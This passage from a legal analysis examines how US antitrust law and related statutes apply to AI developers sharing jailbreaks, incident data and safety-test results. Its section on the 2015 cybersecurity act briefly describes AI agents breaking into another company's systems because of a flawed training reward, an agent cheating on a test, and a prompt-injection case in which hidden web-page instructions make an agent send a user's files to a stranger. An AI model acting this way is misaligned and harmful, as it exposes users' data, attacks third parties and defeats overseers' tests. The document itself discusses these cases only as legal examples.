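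The audit takes staff away from safety work, and closing an exchange would cut off its warnings. Members can limit that damage by keeping separate channels for live attacks, incident statistics and evaluation results, so they can close one and keep the others. They could also give the exchange an end date, perhaps two years away, and renew it only if they can point to fixes that came from it.

### Who may join

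A company left out of the exchange can still sue a developer that follows all eight steps. The law-firm note on Mondaq advises companies to adopt safeguards on participation and to assess whom their collaboration might exclude. Unlike a customer, who would complain that the members learned too much about each other, an excluded company would complain that they should have shared the data with it too.

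In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a news cooperative owned by more than 1,200 newspapers. Members could not sell news to non-members. A newspaper that competed with no member could join easily. If it did compete with a member and that member objected, it had to win a majority vote and pay 10% of everything the cooperative had collected from members in the same field since 1900. For a New York morning paper, that came to $1,432,142.73. The applicant also had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services and, if the competing member asked, have those services supplied to that member.

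The Court held that the by-laws were unlawful on their face, so the government did not have to show how many newspapers they had harmed. The cooperative argued that other agencies sold news and that its own news was not indispensable, but the justices refused to make indispensability the test. They repeated an earlier warning that companies cannot evade the Sherman Act "by good motives". Under the decree, the cooperative could still restrict membership, but local members could not set conditions for a competitor's admission. The by-laws had to state that an applicant's effect on its competitors would not count in the decision.

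The courts objected to the ban on supplying non-members in combination with the admission rules, but did not hold it illegal by itself. A risk-data exchange can therefore reasonably argue for sharing working jailbreaks only among its members, provided that outsiders can join on neutral terms. It should charge newcomers a share of the running costs rather than compensation for the rivals they will take business from. It should also be careful about requiring newcomers to hand over their entire archive of past test results to join.

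Forty years later the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule for such cases. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The expelled firm could still buy at members' prices but lost its yearly rebate. The Court declined to condemn the expulsion automatically, reserving per se treatment for expulsions by a cooperative with "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". It also held that antitrust law does not require joint ventures to give anyone a hearing.

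An exchange limited to the largest developers fits that exception closely. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built an exchange out of the safety talks described in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) and turned away a smaller developer. They might well have market power. Whether the data was essential would depend on the kind of data. A small developer can find many jailbreaks itself, but it can't learn on its own that criminals used a new method at three other companies yesterday. Business customers might also start asking suppliers whether they belong to the exchange, in which case membership itself would affect who wins contracts.

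An exchange can have good reasons to reject an applicant. A company with weak security could leak working jailbreaks to criminals, and one that never contributes would benefit from the others' work without adding to it. In *Northwest*, the Supreme Court accepted that a cooperative needs to set and enforce reasonable rules, but added that an expulsion unrelated to the cooperative's legitimate purposes might suggest an anticompetitive motive. So although the law doesn't require written reasons and an appeal, an exchange should offer both to help show that it rejected an applicant for poor security and not to hold back a competitor.

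Members should also stay free to warn outsiders. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit considered a journalist's claim against the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which had refused to admit her. As quoted in Go Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, the judges distinguished the association from the Associated Press, a news cooperative, partly because the cooperative "expressly forbade members from dealing with" outsiders. Developers in California could cite this distinction if their exchange lets any member pass a warning to a nonmember.

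### When rivals write the safety test

An exchange may develop a common test and a mark for models that pass it. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court let a maker of gas heaters sue a trade association that had denied it such a mark. The association tested burners for safety and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. In its complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the tests followed no valid or consistent standard, and that competing manufacturers had representatives on the committee that decided the results. The seal mattered because gas distributors also belonged to the association. Whittemore, in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas & Coke Co*, recounts that some of them refused to supply gas for burners without it.

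Something similar could happen in AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and run the largest cloud-computing businesses. If they agreed not to host any model without the exchange's safety mark, a small developer could lose access to the computers it needs to serve customers. An exchange can publish test results with much less antitrust risk if each cloud company decides for itself how to respond.

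Incumbents can also capture a standard by controlling the vote. *Allied Tube*, mentioned above, began when a company developed plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and asked a private association to approve it in a national electrical code. Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* notes that many state and local governments adopt the code with little change, and that many inspectors and contractors reject products outside it. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, and the proposal failed 394 to 390. A jury awarded the plastic conduit company $3.8 million before trebling, according to Judge Lumbard's opinion in the appeals court.

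The steel maker argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which the *Noerr* doctrine protects. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* because the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition. The Court did not treat the association as a legislature just because governments often copied its code. AI developers who write a test together should expect courts to deny them *Noerr* protection too, even if they hope a state will adopt the test.

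For example, a group of large developers might require every approved model to have a monitoring system that its developer can use to cut off dangerous users. This could improve safety, but it would also exclude most freely downloadable models, because customers run them on their own computers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks that many safety concerns are genuine but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open models trailed the leading closed American ones by a little over four months. A closed-model developer facing such close competition has a commercial reason to prefer a test that open models fail.

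The test might still be right, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Courts are poorly equipped to judge whether it is, so they will probably look at how the members chose it. Members can strengthen their case by giving independent experts most of the votes, publishing the technical reasons for the test and letting a developer show that it achieves the same aim another way.

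### The criticism of Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The organisations use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release publicly. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and about 40 other organisations got access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

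Madhavi Singh, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that the project risks violating Section 1 because powerful companies are sharing technical data and best practices in private, which could align their behaviour in the market. She also objects to the limited membership, because Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller browser makers can't, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms lack. If Anthropic later releases the model to everyone, she argues, the excluded companies will be more exposed to attackers than the partners are. Singh also finds it unclear how anyone decided which companies maintain "critical internet infrastructure". She suspects that the security rationale could hide a commercial motive, and recalls that OpenAI once called GPT-2 potentially too dangerous to release, then released it without the large-scale harms it had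 warned of.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered Singh directly, but it has since loosened the arrangement. In May it said partners could share the threats they found with each other, outside companies, governments, the public and the media. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes a spokesperson as saying that partners had asked for the original confidentiality and that the company had adapted it "for maximum defensive impact". *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the project beyond its initial partners in June. OpenAI had meanwhile launched its own security programme, Daybreak, so an excluded company could ask OpenAI for access instead.

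These changes weaken the comparison with the news cooperative, whose members could not pass news to outsiders. The comparison also depends on who chose the partners. A single company is usually free to decide who may buy its product. If Anthropic alone chose the partners, its refusal of a small browser maker was not a group boycott. If Google had a say in whether a rival browser got access, the case would look much more like that of the newspapers in 1945. Singh calls the exclusion a collective decision but gives no evidence that the partners voted on it.

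Singh's point about the head start still holds, because a company that gets the flaws fixed in April is safer than one that waits until June. But any gradual release has that effect, and releasing Mythos to everybody at once might have helped attackers most. Her suggestion that the project may be an illegal cartel seems less useful than her proposal that the companies ask DOJ to review limits on the information shared, the period of exclusivity and the permitted uses.

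### Open admission, tiers and publication

An exchange has broadly three ways to avoid serving only a select group. It can admit any developer that meets published rules, give different groups different amounts of data, or publish the results.

| | Open admission | Tiered access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the data | Any developer that meets neutral security rules | All members get most of it, and vetted members also get live attack data | Everyone, including customers |
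| Risk of an exclusion claim | Low if the exchange applies its rules evenly | Higher, especially if the tiers follow company size | Very low |
| Risk that rivals compete less | Depends on the fields | Highest in a small top tier | Usually lower for released models, because customers also benefit |
| Risk that criminals get the data | Grows with each member | Lower for live data | Highest |
| Suits | Attack methods that members can already block | Attacks in progress and working jailbreaks | Scores for released models and yearly totals |

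Open admission raises the risk of a leak, because each new member is another place from which data can escape. If every member has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five members and almost 40% with 50.

Tiers reduce that risk, and developers already use them for their products. By June, Anthropic was offering a new version of Mythos only to vetted companies and a more guarded model, Fable 5, to everyone else, as Masnick and Gellis describe. But a company in the lower tier might still sue. A footnote in *Northwest* leaves open per se treatment for a group that deals with an outsider on unequal terms, if those terms put the outsider at a severe competitive disadvantage. An exchange can reduce this legal risk by admitting companies to the top tier based on their security and their ability to act on a warning. It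 should also send the same information to the lower tier as soon as the immediate danger has passed, perhaps two weeks later.

The best arrangement is probably to publish whatever attackers can't use, open the main exchange to any reasonably secure developer, and reserve a small tier for ongoing attacks. That tier should contain no business data, because it is where a few large rivals talk most freely.

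### Signs that an exchange is going wrong

Exchanges seldom turn into conspiracies in one meeting. Counsel and the auditor should look for small changes such as these:

- Members mention launch dates, even vaguely, as in "we'll have something much stronger by the summer".
- Somebody asks why a rival has not delayed its model.
- Product managers or sales staff join calls, or ask the safety team for a summary.
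- Members try to work out which company supplied an anonymous figure, as some pork processors did with the Agri Stats reports.
- The conversation continues in private messages after the lawyer has left.
- The intermediary starts to advise members on when to release their models.
- Members discuss how strong a competitor an applicant would be, rather than whether it can keep data secure.
- A board paper uses shared results to argue that the company can afford to spend less on its next model.

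An engineer can ask out of honest alarm whether a rival will delay its release. If developer B's model has the same flaw as A's, and A has held its model back, A's staff will naturally wonder whether B will do the same. But asking makes B's release date a matter for the group to discuss. B's engineer should decline to answer, and the lawyer should end that part of the discussion and record the objection. A can still send B the details of the flaw.

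If the questions continue, a developer should leave and say why. Staying without objecting is risky because a court may treat continued attendance as agreement. In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court accepted that a company can withdraw from a conspiracy by acting against its aims and communicating this in a way reasonably likely to reach the other conspirators. A short letter to every member would communicate the withdrawal. The developer should then make its own release decisions and keep records showing how it made them.

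## Statutes and clearance procedures that reduce the risk

Even a carefully designed exchange can lead to a lawsuit, and a plaintiff who wins collects triple damages. Congress and the agencies have created several ways to reduce that risk. A research statute cuts the damages, a cybersecurity statute exempts some exchanges from antitrust law, and either agency can tell a company in advance whether it expects to sue. Developers can also send their data to the government rather than to each other. No single option fully covers evaluation results, incident data and risk estimates, so a lawyer will usually have to combine them.

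### The research act

Felstead recounts that in the early 1980s, supporters of joint research argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. Congress responded with a statute in 1984 and later widened it to cover joint production and bodies that write technical standards. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law, but it makes a lawsuit less dangerous for companies in a "joint venture". A joint venture can be as simple as a contract between two companies to study something together. The definition includes experiments, testing and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information".

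A joint project to test models for dangerous capabilities easily fits that definition. Sharing warnings about live attacks fits less well, because a warning isn't obviously research. The developers can strengthen their case by basing the agreement on a research purpose, such as studying how criminals get past safeguards and testing ways to stop them, provided they actually do the research.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to a joint research venture that qualifies, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The developers don't have to file anything to get this protection. It is more useful when rivals divide up work than when they only exchange data, which courts would normally judge under the rule of reason anyway. If one developer builds a test for hacking and another builds one for biological weapons, a plaintiff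 might accuse them of dividing research, much as colluding companies divide customers. The act stops a court from condemning that arrangement automatically.

The limit on damages is worth more. The customer in the earlier example, who overpaid by $10 million, would recover that amount plus attorneys' fees and interest from when the harm began, instead of three times the overpayment. At 4% interest for three years, the total is about $11.2 million plus fees. The limit also applies to suits by state attorneys general and to claims under state law. If a developer defeats a frivolous suit, the court must order the plaintiff to pay the developer's legal costs.

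The act doesn't limit injunctions, though, so a court could still order a notified venture to stop. The *Buist* subscribers want an injunction as well as damages.

### Filing on time

To get the lower damages, a member must notify DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing the written agreement. The notification names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The agencies keep the rest confidential.

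The lower damages apply only to suits that begin after the notification takes effect, which happens on publication or 30 days after filing, whichever comes first. If developers sign on 1 March and file on 30 May, the last permitted day, they may have no protection until 29 June, and a customer who sues before then can claim triple damages. They should therefore file on the day they sign. They must also report any change in membership within 90 days, which is easy to forget when an exchange is growing.

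An exchange that is already running may be past the filing deadline. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so the deadline for filing it passed by late June. A group that missed the deadline would probably have to sign a new agreement for a new project and file that.

### What the research act leaves out

Some activities fall outside the definition of a joint venture and get none of these protections. Exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution counts as part of the venture only if the venture reasonably requires it. The same rule applies to information about products that the members make separately.

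Two developers that test each other's models may need to compare the costs of the tests so that they can split them, but they don't need to know what the other charges its customers. They have more reason to discuss launch dates, because a test should finish before the model launches, but developer A can tell developer B that it needs the results by 1 May without saying that the model goes on sale on 12 May. Sharing a forecast of what A's next model will be able to do is harder to justify, because the forecast may be information about A's own production and B can usually run its half of the project without it.

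The act's protection excludes nearly any agreement that restricts what a member makes or sells outside the venture, even if the venture needs the restriction. Developers who promised not to launch their models during a three-week joint test could still defend the promise as ancillary to the test, but they would face triple damages if they lost. Holland & Knight describes the act's protection for pacing agreements as only partial, and a bare promise to slow down probably gets no protection.

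A body that writes a common safety test can also qualify for rule-of-reason treatment and single damages if it is open, balances the interests involved, allows appeals and works by consensus. A group of six large developers would struggle to show that it balances those interests. The protection covers only the body, not the companies that take part in its work. If developers packed a committee to keep out a rival's product, as the steel makers did to keep out plastic conduit, they would still face triple damages.

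### The cybersecurity act of 2015

An exchange that meets the terms of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't violate the antitrust laws. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* (2015), lets private entities give each other "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate threats to computer systems. They don't need a permit or have to tell the government. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2015) requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over such sharing, which could save a developer years of litigation.

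To qualify for this protection, developers must be sharing for a cybersecurity purpose. Before sending an indicator, they must also remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. The recipient must protect the data and obey any lawful limits the sender puts on its use.

The act also doesn't permit boycotts, price fixing or exchanges of "price or cost information, customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning", according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* (2015). In the incident report that A's lawyer marked up, the act therefore wouldn't cover the cost of the fix, the reseller's customers or the model due in May. Sharing those fields would not automatically be illegal, but A would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

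### Four AI incidents under the 2015 act

The act defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including "a method of defeating a security control", a security vulnerability and the harm an incident causes. A threat is, roughly, an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to damage the system's security or the data in it. It matters for AI that Congress was thinking about computers and data, not dangerous knowledge.

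Whether a jailbreak qualifies depends on what it is for. If hidden instructions on a web page make an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, the method defeats a control that protects data, so developers can share it under the act. Splitting a request for malware into harmless-looking parts probably qualifies too, because the result attacks other people's computers. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a drug is much harder to fit within the act, because no system or data has come under attack. The act also excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking a consumer product's terms of service. A developer that wants the exemption should therefore sort its jailbreaks by what they lead to.

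Stolen model weights are the easiest case, because a thief who copies them from a developer's servers has carried out a traditional attack on an information system. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer can tell its rivals how the thief got in, what the thief took and what harm could follow. Describing the harm needs some care if the stolen model is unreleased. Rivals may need to know that criminals now have a capable hacking tool, but they don't need the full test results or the planned launch date.

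An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, also fits the definition of a threat. The definition depends on the action and doesn't seem to require a human attacker. Network traces and the method of entry are therefore indicators. It is less clear whether developers could share their analysis of why the agents attacked, such as a flaw in their training rewards. They could argue that this analysis helps prevent the next attack, since the exemption also covers assistance with prevention. The argument is weaker for an agent that cheats on a test without attacking any system.

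A score that measures whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon is outside the act because it describes a danger to people rather than to an information system. It is doubtful whether the act covers even the score from the test of 100 simulated company networks, because that score measures a general ability and doesn't describe a particular threat. If the model is unreleased, a plaintiff could also argue that the score reveals future competitive planning.

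Practitioners think the act covers a fair amount of what AI developers need. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. Felstead sees "some merit" in reading the act to cover research that developers share with one another, but thinks an express provision would be prudent.

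### Whether the 2015 act is still in force

The act was in force in early December 2026. Congress originally enacted it for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods through temporary spending laws, the latest of which extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal of the act because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Supporters have instead turned to the annual defence bill, whose House version would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk. But in July the Senate failed to start debate on its own version, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's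 future as uncertain.

On 3 December, Congress still had to pass both the defence bill and a new spending law, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* calls another temporary spending law apparently inevitable. Such a law could well renew the act again, as earlier ones did, but a lawyer should check that the act has been renewed before relying on it.

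If the act lapses, developers keep their protection for whatever they shared while it was in force, so an exchange should record the date and time of each message. If A sent a jailbreak on 10 December, before a lapse, that disclosure would still be exempt in January, but one made during the lapse might not be. One Senate bill would have retroactively protected sharing during the 2025 lapse, but developers should not count on Congress to do that.

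The short renewals don't seem to have stopped established groups from sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. It might likewise discourage developers who want to set up an exchange now.

### The 2014 statement by DOJ and the FTC

In April 2014, before Congress passed the 2015 act, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure companies by issuing the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

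The agencies gave their reasons in the order of a rule-of-reason analysis. Companies almost always share this information to protect their networks, which is a valuable purpose. The information is usually very technical. A threat signature, for example, is a string of data that identifies a piece of malware. It helps a company block the malware but reveals nothing about a rival's prices or plans. The agencies therefore thought that sharing such information was unlikely to raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation. But they called the analysis "intensely fact-driven" and warned that companies could still violate antitrust law if they used an exchange as a cover for fixing prices.

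Most of this reasoning applies directly to attack methods and technical traces from AI incidents. It applies much less to capability scores for unreleased models, because they can reveal the kind of business plans the agencies contrasted with threat information.

The statement only expresses the agencies' enforcement intentions, so it has the same limits as their other guidance. It is also weaker now because it relies heavily on the 2000 Guidelines and cites the healthcare statements, and the agencies have since withdrawn both. However, it also relies on *Gypsum*, which is still good law. Officials have talked about updating the statement for AI. For now, a lawyer can cite it to show that good-faith sharing about attacks is not the kind of conduct prosecutors pursue, but it would be a poor substitute for the 2015 act if that act expired.

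### Business review letters

Developers who want an answer about their own exchange can ask DOJ for a business review letter, in which DOJ says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal. The process works roughly like this:

1. The developers write to the head of the Antitrust Division before they start, because DOJ reviews only proposed conduct.
2. They describe the exchange fully, including who takes part, what they will share and what safeguards they will use, and supply the relevant documents.
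3. DOJ asks questions, and may talk to customers and competitors.
4. DOJ replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it might, or that it won't give a view.
5. It publishes the request and the reply. Supporting documents normally become public too, unless the developers show good reason to keep them confidential.

DOJ's rules set no deadline, and a review can take months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the agencies promised to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. Singh notes that DOJ issued several letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment and medicines. Developers could reasonably ask for similar speed if criminals were already exploiting a dangerous flaw in several companies' models.

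The letter states DOJ's intention only as of the day it is issued, so DOJ can still sue later. According to its rules, however, DOJ has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full and truthful disclosure. That makes a letter valuable to individual executives, who could otherwise face prison. Others can still sue, and the letter covers only what the developers described. If they get a letter for exchanging jailbreaks and later want to add scores for unreleased models, they will need to ask again.

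One drawback is that the request is public. A plaintiff's lawyer can read it, and the *Buist* complaint shows how a plaintiff can present a company's legal caution as an admission. But it is hard to portray a group as a secret conspiracy when it has told DOJ exactly what it plans to do. The request can describe the types of information the group would share without including any working jailbreaks.

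### Two letters about cybersecurity exchanges

In 2000, the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry, asked the Department of Justice (DOJ) for a letter about its plan for energy companies to share information on threats to their increasingly connected computer systems. The companies would exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and might later discuss live attacks, but they would not discuss equipment prices or recommend any supplier. DOJ (2000) replied on 2 October that it did not intend to sue. It thought the bans on discussing "price, purchasing and future product innovation" should be enough to avoid any threat to competition. It added that the exchange could help competition if it made security cheaper and customers got some of the saving.

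The ban on discussing future products matters most for AI developers. Power companies could easily promise not to discuss product innovation, because it had little to do with keeping hackers out of their systems. An AI safety team, however, may be most worried about a model that its company hasn't released. Developers could follow the 2000 letter quite closely when sharing information about attacks on current models. To share evaluation results for unreleased models, they would have to ask DOJ to accept something that the energy companies had promised to avoid.

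The second letter went to CyberPoint, a security company, in October 2014. Members of its platform, TruSTAR ("True Security Through Anonymous Reporting"), would share data about threats, incidents and attacks and work out solutions together, according to the Department of Justice (2014). Fagan and Dantiki note that the members might be competitors and that the letter generally reaffirmed the April statement. The letter was DOJ's first business review letter since that statement, according to the National Law Review.

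CyberPoint's members would come from several industries, and their reports would be anonymous. Reports exchanged among five frontier developers would be much less anonymous. The developers should say so in their request to DOJ and explain how an intermediary would edit the reports. Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) treats DOJ's CyberPoint letter as a reminder that trade associations should check any proposed exchange for antitrust risk, however useful it may be.

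An older Department of Justice letter may help developers who want to write common safety standards. The department told WSCC, which coordinated the electricity grid in the western United States, that its processes for setting and enforcing reliability criteria did not appear to raise significant risks to competition. A developer that neglects its safeguards is comparable to a power company that neglects its equipment and causes a blackout for its neighbours. But the grid operators agreed on how to keep the power on, so the letter does not cover an agreement to delay a product.

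### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC has a similar procedure. A company describes what it proposes to do, and either the commissioners or their staff reply with an advisory opinion, which the FTC makes public. The commissioners themselves generally answer only new or important questions. The FTC won't advise on a hypothetical plan or on conduct that an agency is already investigating.

An opinion from the commissioners gives a company more protection than one from the staff. The commissioners can withdraw their opinion, but they won't act against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stops the conduct promptly when told to. A staff opinion doesn't bind the commissioners. In 2013 the staff advised a group of money-transfer companies that their planned information exchange was unlikely to harm competition and might help protect consumers, as the agencies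 note in their 2014 statement.

DOJ and the FTC are not bound by each other's answers. If developers have time for only one request, DOJ is usually the better choice because only DOJ can bring criminal charges.

### Reporting to the government separately

A developer that sends its incident reports to a government agency is not making an agreement with its rivals, so Section 1 is unlikely to apply. This is true even if every developer does so, because each deals with the agency separately. The agency can combine the reports, remove business details and warn the whole industry. If a law requires the reports, the fact that every developer files them is even weaker evidence of an agreement.

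Developers lose that advantage if they arrange the reporting among themselves to see each other's data. If five developers agree to send full reports to an agency that will forward them all, unedited, to the other four, a court could treat the agency as an intermediary in an exchange among the developers. To avoid that, the agency should decide what to pass on, and it should not tell one developer about another's unreleased model.

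Singh describes plans for an AI information sharing and analysis center, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security, that would help companies share information about security threats. Many other industries already have such centers. One for AI could speed up warnings, but government supervision alone would not exempt its members from antitrust law. They would still have to rely on the 2015 act or defend their sharing under the rule of reason.

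### Asking the government to act

Developers have more freedom to cooperate when they are petitioning the government. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects joint requests to the government from antitrust liability, even if the companies hope the result will hurt their rivals. Five developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to require 90 days of safety testing before any launch.

The developers could not agree to start observing the 90 days while they waited for an answer, because the doctrine protects their request but not a private agreement to do what they are requesting. It also doesn't cover a sham, where a company uses the process itself to harass a competitor and doesn't care about the result. Developers who prepare a joint letter should not assume that they can show each other their release schedules while doing so. If officials need the schedules, each developer can send its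 own.

### Official encouragement

An official's informal approval does not make cooperation between developers lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programme. Congress had provided a way to get formal approval, and the companies had not used it.

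A supportive phone call from the White House would give developers very little protection against a customer's lawsuit. It might make DOJ reluctant to prosecute and could help show that the developers acted in good faith, but neither would reduce the damages. Developers who receive such encouragement should ask the official to use one of the formal procedures.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

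The strongest formal procedure comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 allows the government to sponsor "voluntary agreements" among competitors, and a company that follows one has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims.

Before the agreement can take effect, the president, or an official acting for him, must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it. The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A federal official runs the meetings, a full record is kept, and DOJ and the FTC monitor the companies. The agreement expires after five years unless the government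 renews it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in August 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement about AI could let developers share urgent warnings about unreleased models, which the 2015 act covers poorly. It could include biological risks if the government treated them as a matter of national defence. In principle, it could also cover a coordinated delay, which no other instrument described here would protect.

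But developers can't create such an agreement without the government. The defence protects only conduct that a company can prove stayed within the agreement's terms, and it doesn't apply if the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The procedure is also slow and fairly public, so it suits a lasting programme better than an urgent warning, and developers would have to set up the agreement before they needed it.

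### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it covers | What it protects against | How developers get it | Where it stops short for risk data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, and exchanges of research information | Per se treatment and, after notification, triple damages | Rule of reason applies automatically; lower damages require notifying both agencies within 90 days of signing | Excludes business information the project doesn't need and nearly all promises about releases; doesn't limit injunctions |
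| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Threats to computer systems, and defences against them | Antitrust liability, and lawsuits over the sharing | Automatic if the sharing meets the act's conditions | Excludes biological scores and product plans; doubtful for many jailbreaks; due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| 2014 DOJ–FTC statement | Technical information about cyber threats | Makes a suit by either agency less likely | Nothing to file | Binds no court or private plaintiff; relies partly on withdrawn guidance |
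| DOJ business review letter | The exact proposal that developers describe | Makes a DOJ suit unlikely and a prosecution very unlikely | Written request before the conduct starts | Can take months; public; doesn't cover later additions or stop other plaintiffs |
| FTC advisory opinion | The exact proposal that a company describes | Makes an FTC case unlikely, especially if the commissioners issue it | Written request | Doesn't bind DOJ, courts or private plaintiffs; unavailable for conduct under investigation |
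| Separate reports to an agency | Any risk data that the agency accepts | A claim that rivals agreed on something | Each developer reports alone | Other developers may get warnings late or not at all |
| Joint petition to government | Requests for laws or official decisions | Antitrust liability for making the request | Nothing to file | Doesn't cover private agreements made while waiting for an answer |
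| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | Whatever the approved agreement covers, possibly including unreleased models and delays | Civil and criminal antitrust claims | Government sponsorship and formal findings | Slow, closely supervised and beyond the developers' control |

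## Whether AI developers need a new exemption or new guidance

Existing statutes and procedures offer developers little protection that they can get quickly for sharing biological test results or scores for unreleased models. A new law or new guidance could fill that gap, but it would help only if antitrust law is what stops developers from sharing. Supporters of an exemption are confident that it is, but their evidence is suggestive, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

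### How much antitrust deters developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have for years asked the government to act and suggested that antitrust is a barrier to working together on security, according to Just Security. The companies put this cautiously. In a statement quoted by Felstead, for example, Anthropic said that "clarity on antitrust regulation would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate", but did not claim that its lawyers had blocked a particular project.

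Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers go further at off-the-record events, where they often blame the lack of cooperation on in-house lawyers' antitrust worries. The employees may well be right, but outsiders can't check which projects they meant or whether the lawyers had other objections too. The article isn't neutral either, since its authors drafted a legislative proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors of the bill that the article recommends.

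The article also cites a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow hardly any contact between ordinary employees of rival developers. That prediction was too strong, since six rivals signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew their general guidelines.

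The best evidence that developers need an exemption or guidance is Chris Meserole's testimony to Congress, described above, that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation. Meserole runs the Forum, and its members would benefit from an exemption, but he made the claim on the record and about one specific conversation.

Some deterrence may also go unrecorded, because a researcher who expects legal review to take weeks may never ask for permission. According to Just Security, this is a particular problem for startups, which have fewer lawyers. Something similar happened in cybersecurity. By the time they issued their 2014 statement, the agencies had found that some companies hesitated to share threat information because of legal advice about antitrust. The agencies had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, and they considered most of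 that sharing lawful.

But two public statements in September 2026 suggest that this fear has not stopped all cooperation. On September 15, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to NDTV Profit. If he was right, Anthropic was already in these talks when its chief executive asked for a waiver. Presumably it wanted protection for something more ambitious, such as limits on development.

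Two days later Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. He added, "That meeting hasn't been requested" (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). A company that badly wanted to share data and feared a DOJ lawsuit would probably have asked for a meeting, though its lawyers may have preferred to avoid attention.

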